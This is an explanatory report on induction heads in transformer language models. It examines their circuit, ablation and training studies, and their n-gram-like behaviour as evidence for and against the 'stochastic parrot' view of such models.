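# Induction heads as evidence for and against the stochastic parrot view of language models

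## The stochastic parrot claim and how an induction head works

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, gradually adjusting its numerical weights so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Models trained this way can answer questions, translate and write computer code, and people disagree about what goes on inside them when they do.

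*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave critics of language models a name for them, "stochastic parrots". Nine months later, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzed some very small language models at the AI company Anthropic and described a component called the induction head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt (the text the model has been given) and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. Some readers take this as proof that models run real algorithms, while others take it as proof that they only continue patterns. Judging between these readings requires knowing fairly exactly what the parrot claim is and what an induction head does.

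### The claim of 2021

Most of the parrot paper is about other matters, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in large collections of web text. The famous sentence comes at the end of a discussion of why machine text looks coherent to readers. In it, Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" and "without any reference to meaning". Linguistic forms are the observable strings of a language, as opposed to what they mean or refer to.

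Bender and colleagues wrote the stochastic parrot claim as a single description, which this report splits into three parts only for clarity. The training-data part is that a model's output recombines sequences from its training text. The statistics part is that the model recombines them according to co-occurrence probabilities, or which forms tend to appear together. The meaning part is that nothing in the process refers to meaning. Each part could be true without the others. For example, a program might follow a general rule instead of a table of frequencies and still have no contact with meaning.

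The paper supports these parts unevenly. On training data, Bender and colleagues point out that very large models follow their training text so closely that other researchers had extracted personal information from one. On statistics, they group modern models with the older n-gram models because both learn by predicting strings. N-gram models count how often each word followed each short sequence of words, usually five or fewer, and Bender and colleagues grant that the newer models use far longer stretches of text. They don't explain the steps by which a modern model gets from prompt to prediction.

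"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues at greatest length for the part of its claim about meaning. According to the paper, readers make sense of a text by building a partial picture of its author and of what the author wanted to convey, and they do this by habit even when there is no author. Machine text has no communicative intent behind it, the paper argues, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", so readers supply the coherence themselves.

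### Form, meaning and an octopus

That argument rests on an earlier and more careful one in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which defines meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents. M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is a piece of language and i is something a speaker can use it to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window somebody wants open. Understanding means recovering i when given e. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression, but this too has to connect with something outside language, for instance by being true or false of a world.

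According to the argument, a learner that receives only form sees expressions (e) but never intents (i). Nothing in its data determines which intents go with which expressions, so it cannot learn the relation between them, however much form it receives.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can still reuse something B wrote in reply to similar messages ("Cool idea, great job!"), and A may well accept this because A supplies the meaning. But when a bear attacks and A begs for a way to make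 a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never linked the word "stick" to actual sticks. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, still summarises the thought experiment as showing that an octopus given only form learns only patterns in form.

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn from string prediction alone, a limit that people who later use the argument sometimes forget. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning if its training also includes photographs, or reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. They argue that a model trained only on the text of Java programs would not learn what the programs do. But public code also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and they concede that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to meaning.

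Bender and Koller allow the octopus to generalise: it can notice that "mango" and "coconut" appear in similar places and treat them alike. Finding an ingenious mechanism for handling form inside a language model would therefore not refute their main argument. One of their supporting replies is more vulnerable. To the objection that enough text might let the octopus keep up the pretence forever, they answer that people always have new things to convey, so it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This assumes that coping with new messages means storing more responses. A mechanism that handles unfamiliar strings by rule would weaken that reply.

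Bender and colleagues wrote the parrot paper in 2020 and published it in March 2021. Elhage and colleagues published the first description of the induction head on 22 December 2021, so Bender and colleagues did not consider the circuit when they wrote their famous sentence. They did call for this general kind of research, urging the field to focus less on test scores and to work on "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks in question".

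### The two-head circuit

The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds another vector to the one at each position. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

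An attention head is the component of a layer that lets one position read information from earlier positions. From the vector at position i it computes a query, qᵢ, and from the vector at each position j up to and including i it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head brings over:

weight of j for i: αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

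output at i: Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

A head "attends" to a token when its attention weight on that token is large. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head has two separable functions. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and its values determine what information it moves from them.

Given the prompt "qel vop mur qel", in which each invented word is a single token, an induction head makes "vop" the likely next token. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer to do this.

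1. In the earlier layer a previous-token head attends, at every position, to the position just before. It copies the identity of that token into a spare portion of the current vector. The vector at "vop" now carries a mark to the effect of "preceded by qel", and the vector at "mur" carries "preceded by vop".
2. In the later layer the induction head is at work on the second "qel". Its query amounts to a search for the mark "preceded by qel". Its keys come from the marks, so the key at "vop" matches and the others do not. The head attends to "vop".
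3. The value it brings over carries the identity of "vop", and adding this to the vector at the second "qel" raises the logit of "vop".

If the text does continue with "vop", the same search then finds "mur", and the circuit can reproduce a whole passage by repeating this step. When no earlier copy exists, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special start token and contribute almost nothing.

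An induction head works because each token's key describes the previous token instead of the token itself. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. Only one head in the first layer fed noticeably into the second. It attended mostly to the previous token, and the heads it fed were the induction heads. They then gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. When the string repeated, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier.

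In a later study, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to supply the label of an item from a list of item-label pairs. In the trained weights, the first layer attends to the previous position, which marks each label with its item. The second layer attends to the label whose mark matches the queried item, and the output step passes that label on. They also retrained a simplified version of the model, letting only the three numbers that make up this circuit change, and learning went about as before, even slightly faster.

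### What a table or a single layer cannot do

The smallest transformer has no attention layers, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. At best, it approximates a table of how often each token followed every other token in training. The table has no useful entry for "qel", which never occurred in training, and its predictions after "qel" are the same in every text. An induction head needs no such entry, because its rule "applies regardless of what A and B are", as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

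The example rules out a table fixed at the end of training. It doesn't rule out a program that starts with no data and counts word pairs in the prompt, which would also predict "vop". The induction head depends on training too, because its rule improves predictions only if sequences in ordinary text tend to recur. The circuit is therefore evidence against the idea that every prediction is a look-up of stored sequences, but much less clearly evidence against the idea that prediction is based on co-occurrence.

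A model with one attention layer can use more than word pairs, but its behavior can still be written as tables. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model with only attention works as a set of "skip-trigrams". Each skip-trigram makes one token more likely when a second token appeared somewhere earlier and a third is the current token. They also found a typical error, in which a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". Many heads in these models copy earlier tokens, but which tokens they copy depends on learned associations between the current token and each candidate. At the second "qel", such a head has no learned association that favors "vop" over "mur".

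A single layer cannot produce the attention weights an induction head needs, because the key at "vop" depends only on "vop" and its position. No earlier head has added information about the word before it.

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task as outputting, at each position, the token that immediately followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is none. For "qel vop mur qel", the correct outputs are blank, blank, blank, "vop". They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for texts of n tokens only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision.

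In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, split an input made of k pairs of symbols and a final "?". Alice knows the second symbol of every pair, each a 0 or a 1. Bob knows the first symbols, which are all 0 except for a single "?". To solve the task, the model must output, at the final "?", the symbol that follows Bob's "?". Each head in a one-layer model only computes a weighted average over positions, so Alice can send the total for her positions and Bob can add his own to finish the calculation. Her message takes roughly h × m × p bits. But Alice does not know which of her k symbols Bob needs, so her message must have at least k bits to work in every case, which means h × m × p must be at least roughly k. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which builds transformers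 by hand for given tasks, also reports that a one-layer model cannot do this task if its size does not grow with the text.

The theorem constrains practical models less than it seems to. With twelve heads and vectors of a few hundred numbers, the product is already in the thousands before counting precision, while Olsson and colleagues worked with texts of 512 tokens. At that length, the bound may not rule out induction heads in a one-layer model. The explanation about keys better accounts for why small one-layer models never develop them.

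### Two definitions of an induction head

So far, "induction head" has meant one half of a known mechanism. In small models, researchers have shown, weight by weight, how this mechanism produces its prediction. This analysis is much harder in large models, which have dozens of layers and another type of layer (MLPs) between the attention layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined the induction head by what it does, and conceded that their group's earlier paper had been "a bit vague on the exact definition".

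The test for induction heads uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens excludes simpler heads that copy whichever earlier word would plausibly fit next.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this. Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. For each token in a repeat, they measure the head's attention to the tokens that came right after the earlier copies. In the last repeat, those tokens are 24, 49 and 74 places back. The score is the average of these attention weights, averaged again over ten such texts. (Their appendix says "preceded" where the definition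 requires "followed", a slip they corrected elsewhere in the paper.) A separate score measures copying. Heads fall along a continuum on both scores, but a clear group scores well above chance.

In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score agrees well with a measure taken from the weights, so the behaviour and the mechanism occur together. This can't be assumed for large models. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, argues that people constantly make this assumption when they explain the two-head mechanism and then cite results about heads identified by behaviour. The essay notes that repetition is about the only pattern a head can exploit in random tokens. A head that does something richer on natural text may fall back on induction on random tokens and get a high score.

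The mechanism is an incomplete description even in two-layer models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the heads' attention with idealised versions and measuring how much of each head's contribution to prediction survived. For the previous-token head, a perfect "look one back" rule kept 99%. For the induction head, the simple matching rule kept about 65%, and allowing it to match two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. The textbook circuit therefore captures most of what the induction head does in a model of that size, but leaves perhaps a quarter unexplained. For a head in the middle of a large model, a high score shows that it can do induction, but not how it does it or what else it does.

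### Two measures of in-context learning

Induction heads became well known because Olsson and colleagues proposed that they produce most in-context learning. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, which can give different results.

The more familiar measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model completes a new example correctly after seeing a few worked ones in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference. Loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next, and they compared the average loss at the 500th token of a text with that at the 50th. A larger drop means the model has gained more from the text in between. They called the choice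 of 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrary and found that other positions led to the same conclusions.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the token-loss difference does not isolate any particular ability, because it reflects every way a prompt can help. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a model that gets better at repeating them will show a larger difference even if it has not learned any task from examples.

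## Whether induction heads produce in-context learning: training runs and ablations

How much induction heads bear on the parrot claim depends partly on how much of a model's behavior they explain. They may only help a model repeat names and phrases, which would make them a small part of a large system. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which would mean that a one-line rule underlies a model's ability to pick up a new task from its prompt. The researchers suggested that heads in large models match more loosely than the basic circuit, so that the earlier token only has to resemble the current one, but they called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect. Later experiments have supported the hypothesis for the token-loss difference and weakened it for few-shot accuracy.

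### The jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers, from one-layer models up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never developed them and never gained much from longer text.

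The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall training loss. Predictions of individual tokens also changed as expected if the models had begun to copy. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, prediction improved sharply for the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, but prediction got worse for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

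Induction heads could form at the same time as the jump in in-context learning without causing it. The jump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared in small models trained only on books. But Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each large model, so the shape of the curves is hard to judge. They also point out that other circuits linking heads in different layers might form in the same window. Large models have room for many such circuits, which together could contribute more than induction heads do.

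To get beyond coincidence, they changed the architecture. Their "smeared key" models give every head the information about the previous token that one-layer models otherwise lack, by blending each key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Easy access to the previous token is therefore enough to produce the jump. Olsson and colleagues accept that the experiment is weaker evidence about large models, which might add other mechanisms or come to rely on different ones later in training.

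### What the first ablations covered

A more direct test is ablation, which means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, which had one to six layers. Each time, they removed one head and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They kept the attention weights of later heads fixed, so the test doesn't measure how a previous-token head helps an induction head attend to the right token.

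In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the difference, probably because a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of the language or from earlier text. Damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute, so the token-loss difference can go up when a model gets worse.

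"Unfortunately, we do not have ablations for our full-scale models," Olsson and colleagues write, since the cost of a full set grows faster than the model. They graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
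| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In their results, the token-loss difference after the jump was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of the text. Two models so unequal are very unlikely to be equally good at learning a task from examples, so the token-loss difference is probably a poor guide to that ability.

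### Ablating heads in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) instead measured few-shot accuracy in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They identified the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average on other text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

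In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads cut this to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while ablating random heads cut it only to 85.9%. The drop of 31.6 percentage points was Llama-3-8B's largest with 1% of induction heads ablated, and its largest with 3% ablated was 39.8 points. InternLM2-20B's largest drops were 18.2 points at 1% and 36 points at 3%.

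Ablating induction heads also hurt performance on tasks that require more than matching repeated strings. In one task, the correct label was "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Crosbie and Shutova chose the examples so that the model could not answer by matching words in the new pair to words in the examples. With five examples, ablating 3% of heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 83.1% to 51.6%, while ablating random heads reduced it to 78.8%. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, ablating 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the benefit of having ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

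Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads running and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This did about as much damage as ablating the heads fully in most of the Llama tests, and generally more in InternLM2-20B. They take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. However, the block also stopped the heads from reading the example labels at the point where the model had to answer, so a head that collects information from labels in some other way would probably have failed too.

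This matters because large models contain another kind of head that uses the examples, the function-vector head, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Teams led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel had found that when they extracted this information and added it to a model's computation, the model would do the task without useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

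They scored each head for function-vector behavior in three steps:

1. They averaged the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving a country's capital.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They put the averaged output in place of the head's own output and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

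Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score, and found no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry information about the task.

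To separate the effects, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. When no function-vector heads were deliberately spared, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads did. When the top function-vector heads were spared, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. Both kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew.

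Yin and Steinhardt's finding is limited because they spared the heads that score highly on both measures, so their experiment doesn't show which of those heads' two functions the model relied on. Ablation also tends to miss components that have backups. Crosbie and Shutova describe earlier work by Hritik Bansal and colleagues, who removed up to 70% of the heads in a 66-billion-parameter model with little loss of accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt's result still counts against the idea that larger models need heads specialized in induction for most few-shot tasks.

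A drop in performance after a head is ablated does not mean that the head is solely responsible. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head lowered a copying score in small open models, but removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by a similar amount or more. In a 70-million-parameter model, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP block.

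### Why the choice of measure matters

When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference, their earlier ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the conflict with the 2022 hypothesis therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both predicting later tokens and learning a task from examples.

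Crosbie and Shutova also used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement. But they did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, and their tasks suited induction because the correct label was already in the prompt. A head that finds a similar example and copies its label can answer "Foo" or "Bar", but it can't get "Cairo" from a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing and then gives Egypt.

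### Training a model without the incentive to copy

Induction heads might still be necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads during the training of seven models from Pythia, a family of open research models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and then lost them, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test this, because heads that were necessary during training may no longer be necessary.

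Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. Normally every token counts towards the loss that training reduces. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out of the loss any token that completes a pair already present in the same stretch of text, though the model still reads it. In "qel vop mur qel vop", the second "vop" doesn't count, because an induction head could predict it. The second "qel" does count, because no earlier pair predicts it. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens, which shows how often copying could help with ordinary text.

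Şahin and colleagues trained one model this way and one normally, each with 1 billion parameters. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. When they instead left out the same number of tokens at random, copying accuracy after 5,000 steps was 93.5%, against 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX, so the smaller number of counted tokens did not cause the drop. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, but only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually.

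Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks in which the model must produce the answer itself, with five examples each. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer sometimes appeared among the examples. They therefore ran a second version that excluded it from the examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent for all the tasks and for three groups of them.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard examples | HAPAX, standard examples | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
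|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Word forms and relations (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

Part of the ordinary model's success came from copying. When asked which instrument a musician plays, a task with only four possible answers, it scored 23.9% with standard examples and zero when the correct answer was missing from them. But leaving the answer out also makes every copied answer wrong, so the overall comparison of 22.1% with 15.1% favors a model that copies less. The word-form and translation tasks are a fairer test, since leaving the answer out made almost no difference there. The HAPAX model did better on both. It correctly turned present-tense verbs into the past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary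 model.

It did much worse on tasks where the answer was in the prompt. It scored 19.1% at picking the first of three words, while the ordinary model scored 94.9%.

Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX and still mattered for the tasks, so this kind of few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden appearance of many induction heads. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea is still possible, because the HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy. Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also left out near-matches, excluding 52.5% of all tokens. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, but average task accuracy also fell, to 10.9% with standard examples. The stricter rule also discards useful training material, so the drop in task accuracy doesn't show that the tasks need induction.

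The HAPAX results also suggest that the early jump in the token-loss difference, which inspired the original hypothesis, mostly marks the point at which a model learns to copy. The ordinary model showed this jump, as models had in 2022. In the HAPAX model the token-loss difference got worse over training, although the two models ended up with similar accuracy on the 34 tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a jump, and the two models did not differ significantly.

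The main HAPAX results come from one random seed (one starting point for training) and from models of a size that does poorly on many of these tasks. Two further seeds, run on different hardware, and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave the same general pattern. In that pair, HAPAX scored 25.2% against the other model's 23.0% with standard examples, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer kept out.

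Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite and gave models extra practice at copying. They mixed snippets into the training text, each made of twenty random tokens followed by the same twenty. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks learned from examples. The snippets replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the difference.

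Ablating the top induction heads in that natural-text model reduced its accuracy on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. This drop is larger than Yin and Steinhardt's results would suggest for a model of this size. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, and some of their tasks involve choosing a word from a list in the prompt, where copying can help.

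### Models that reuse their layers

The models discussed so far all have a fixed stack of separate layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues examined two other designs in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). A grown model starts with few layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, after which the copies develop separately. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once for each prediction. They compared one of each with a standard 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters, training all three on the same 100 billion tokens.

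They used Yin and Steinhardt's method of ablating one kind of head while sparing the other, and found the same split in all three models. Ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while ablating induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But when they ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the standard model on both measures.

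Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads that were already doing induction when the model had four layers. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how its developers build it, and a figure measured in one design may not hold for another of the same size.

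## What induction heads match and copy: mathematical analysis and inspection of single heads

Ablations measure how much worse a model performs without its induction heads, but not what those heads compute. The most exact account of the computation supports describing the circuit as pattern continuation. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction circuit can work as an n-gram model that takes its counts from the prompt. Other researchers have inspected single heads in larger models and found that some match more than identical tokens.

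### An n-gram model built from the prompt

In the simplest case, the circuit matches on one token and the prompt has no start token. The head gives a score of β to each position that comes right after an earlier copy of the current token, and a score of 0 to the other positions. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each earlier successor of the current token counts e^β and every other successor counts 1. Dividing by the total turns these counts into probabilities:

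P(m) = (e^β · S(m) + R(m)) / (e^β · S + R)

Here S(m) is the number of times token m followed an earlier copy of the current token, and R(m) is the number of times it followed any other token. S and R are the totals over all tokens.

In the prompt "A B C A B D A", the current token is the last A, and B followed both earlier As. The other successors are C, D and the last two As, including the current token. The first A isn't a successor because nothing comes before it.

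| e^β | B | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (β = 0) | 2/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 20/24 | 2/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| 100 | 200/204 | 2/204 | 1/204 | 1/204 |

When β is 0, a match makes no difference, and the prediction depends only on how common each token is in the prompt. As β grows, the prediction approaches pure word-pair counting, which gives B a probability of 1. For values in between, the prediction is a weighted average of the two. At e^β = 10, the word-pair count has three quarters of the weight and the plain frequencies have one quarter, so the probability of B is about 0.83.

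Builders of n-gram models have long used blends of this kind, called smoothing, because raw counts give a probability of zero to anything that hasn't been seen yet. They fix the proportions in advance, whereas in the induction circuit the proportions depend on the prompt. If A had never occurred before, S would be zero and only the plain frequencies would remain.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove the general result for contexts of any fixed length k. The first layer needs k heads, which copy the tokens one to k places back. The second layer needs one head, which adds a separate β for each place where an earlier context agrees with the current one. Partial matches therefore contribute too, even when only the older token agrees, a case that ordinary n-gram models ignore. A start token adds a second kind of smoothing by drawing a fixed amount of attention weight whatever the prompt contains, which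 has the effect of adding the same small count to every token.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist for a simplified transformer without MLP layers. To test whether training produces such weights, D'Angelo and colleagues generated sequences from random tables that gave the probability of each next token after each pair of tokens, with a vocabulary of five. They trained the simplified model and a standard two-layer transformer on these sequences. In both, first-layer heads learned to copy the tokens one and two places back, and a second-layer head spread its attention over full and partial matches. In one set of sequences, pairs with the same second token tended to have similar continuations. On that set, a hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers predicted about as well as the fully trained models.

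This is good evidence that the circuit continues patterns by counting forms. Bender and colleagues likened language models to n-gram models, and the comparison is exact for this circuit. But the circuit counts which tokens go together in the prompt, not in the training text, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training. Training determines how much weight the circuit gives a match (β).

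### Matches in ordinary prose

Random sequences over five tokens differ greatly from prose. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, looked for the same weighting in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, as it processed passages from four novels. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the usual attention for their distance. The factor was 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. These are averages over all heads. In one strong head, the factor rose from 20.7 for one token to 176.3 for two. The third matching token raises the average less than the second does, which the n-gram theory allows because each position has its own β.

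Induction accounts for little of the model's attention on prose. Oskin excluded the attention that heads leave on start tokens, newlines and similar places when they have nothing to retrieve. Of the rest, 1.7% went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token.

Counting also leaves out how some heads select among earlier occurrences of a token. A word like "the" may have occurred dozens of times, followed by many different nouns. Oskin picked out 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token and tested the rule of predicting whatever followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a basic predictor built from word statistics raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Using the most recent occurrence instead raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule based on the text alone raised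 it by just under 1 point.

In one passage, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", copying from "to tell the coach" in the previous scene. When the heads were right and a rule that looked for the longest matching run of tokens was wrong, the heads had usually chosen an earlier occurrence of the current token with a different token before it. This is partly a result of how Oskin selected the cases, because the two methods differ most where little text matches. Oskin also did not ablate the heads, so the result shows where they attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

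Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) both inspected and ablated induction heads in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They built prompts from a few random tokens arranged in several fixed orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a", so that the token after "c" depends on which order is under way. In three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers came to attend to the successor from the right order as the prompt went on, but those in earlier layers did not. Ablating all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, while ablating equal numbers of other heads did little harm.

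They also ablated a single head that attends to the previous token, in the layer just before one of the induction heads. The induction head still mostly attended to successors, though in the textbook circuit it should no longer have been able to find them. But it almost completely lost the ability to pick successors from the right order. The previous-token head had evidently been passing on information about the wider context as well as the identity of one token.

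The same kind of head also operates on ordinary sentences. Saanum and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge, then the Alamo again, and ends with "San". A later induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. The model could have linked the Alamo to San Antonio from the prompt or from its training, so in natural text even an induction head's attention may depend on both.

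### Heads that match similar words

An attention head compares vectors, so it can match tokens that aren't identical. By the middle of a large model, these vectors carry much more than the identity of a token. If earlier layers give an English word and its French translation similar vectors, a head that matches one can also match the other.

Olsson and colleagues reported two heads of this kind in their 40-layer model. Both also passed their test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens. One, in layer 7, helps with translation between English, French and German. When a sentence has already appeared in another language, the head attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next, skipping forward or back where the word order differs. It does not always raise the score of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers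 process its output further. Its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally.

The other head matches categories. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines from four templates, such as a month followed by an animal or a color followed by an animal, and ended each line with a number identifying its template. At the end of "January bird", the head mostly attended to the earlier line "April fish", which has the same template, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word. Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places, compared with about 25% if it were spread evenly over the four templates.

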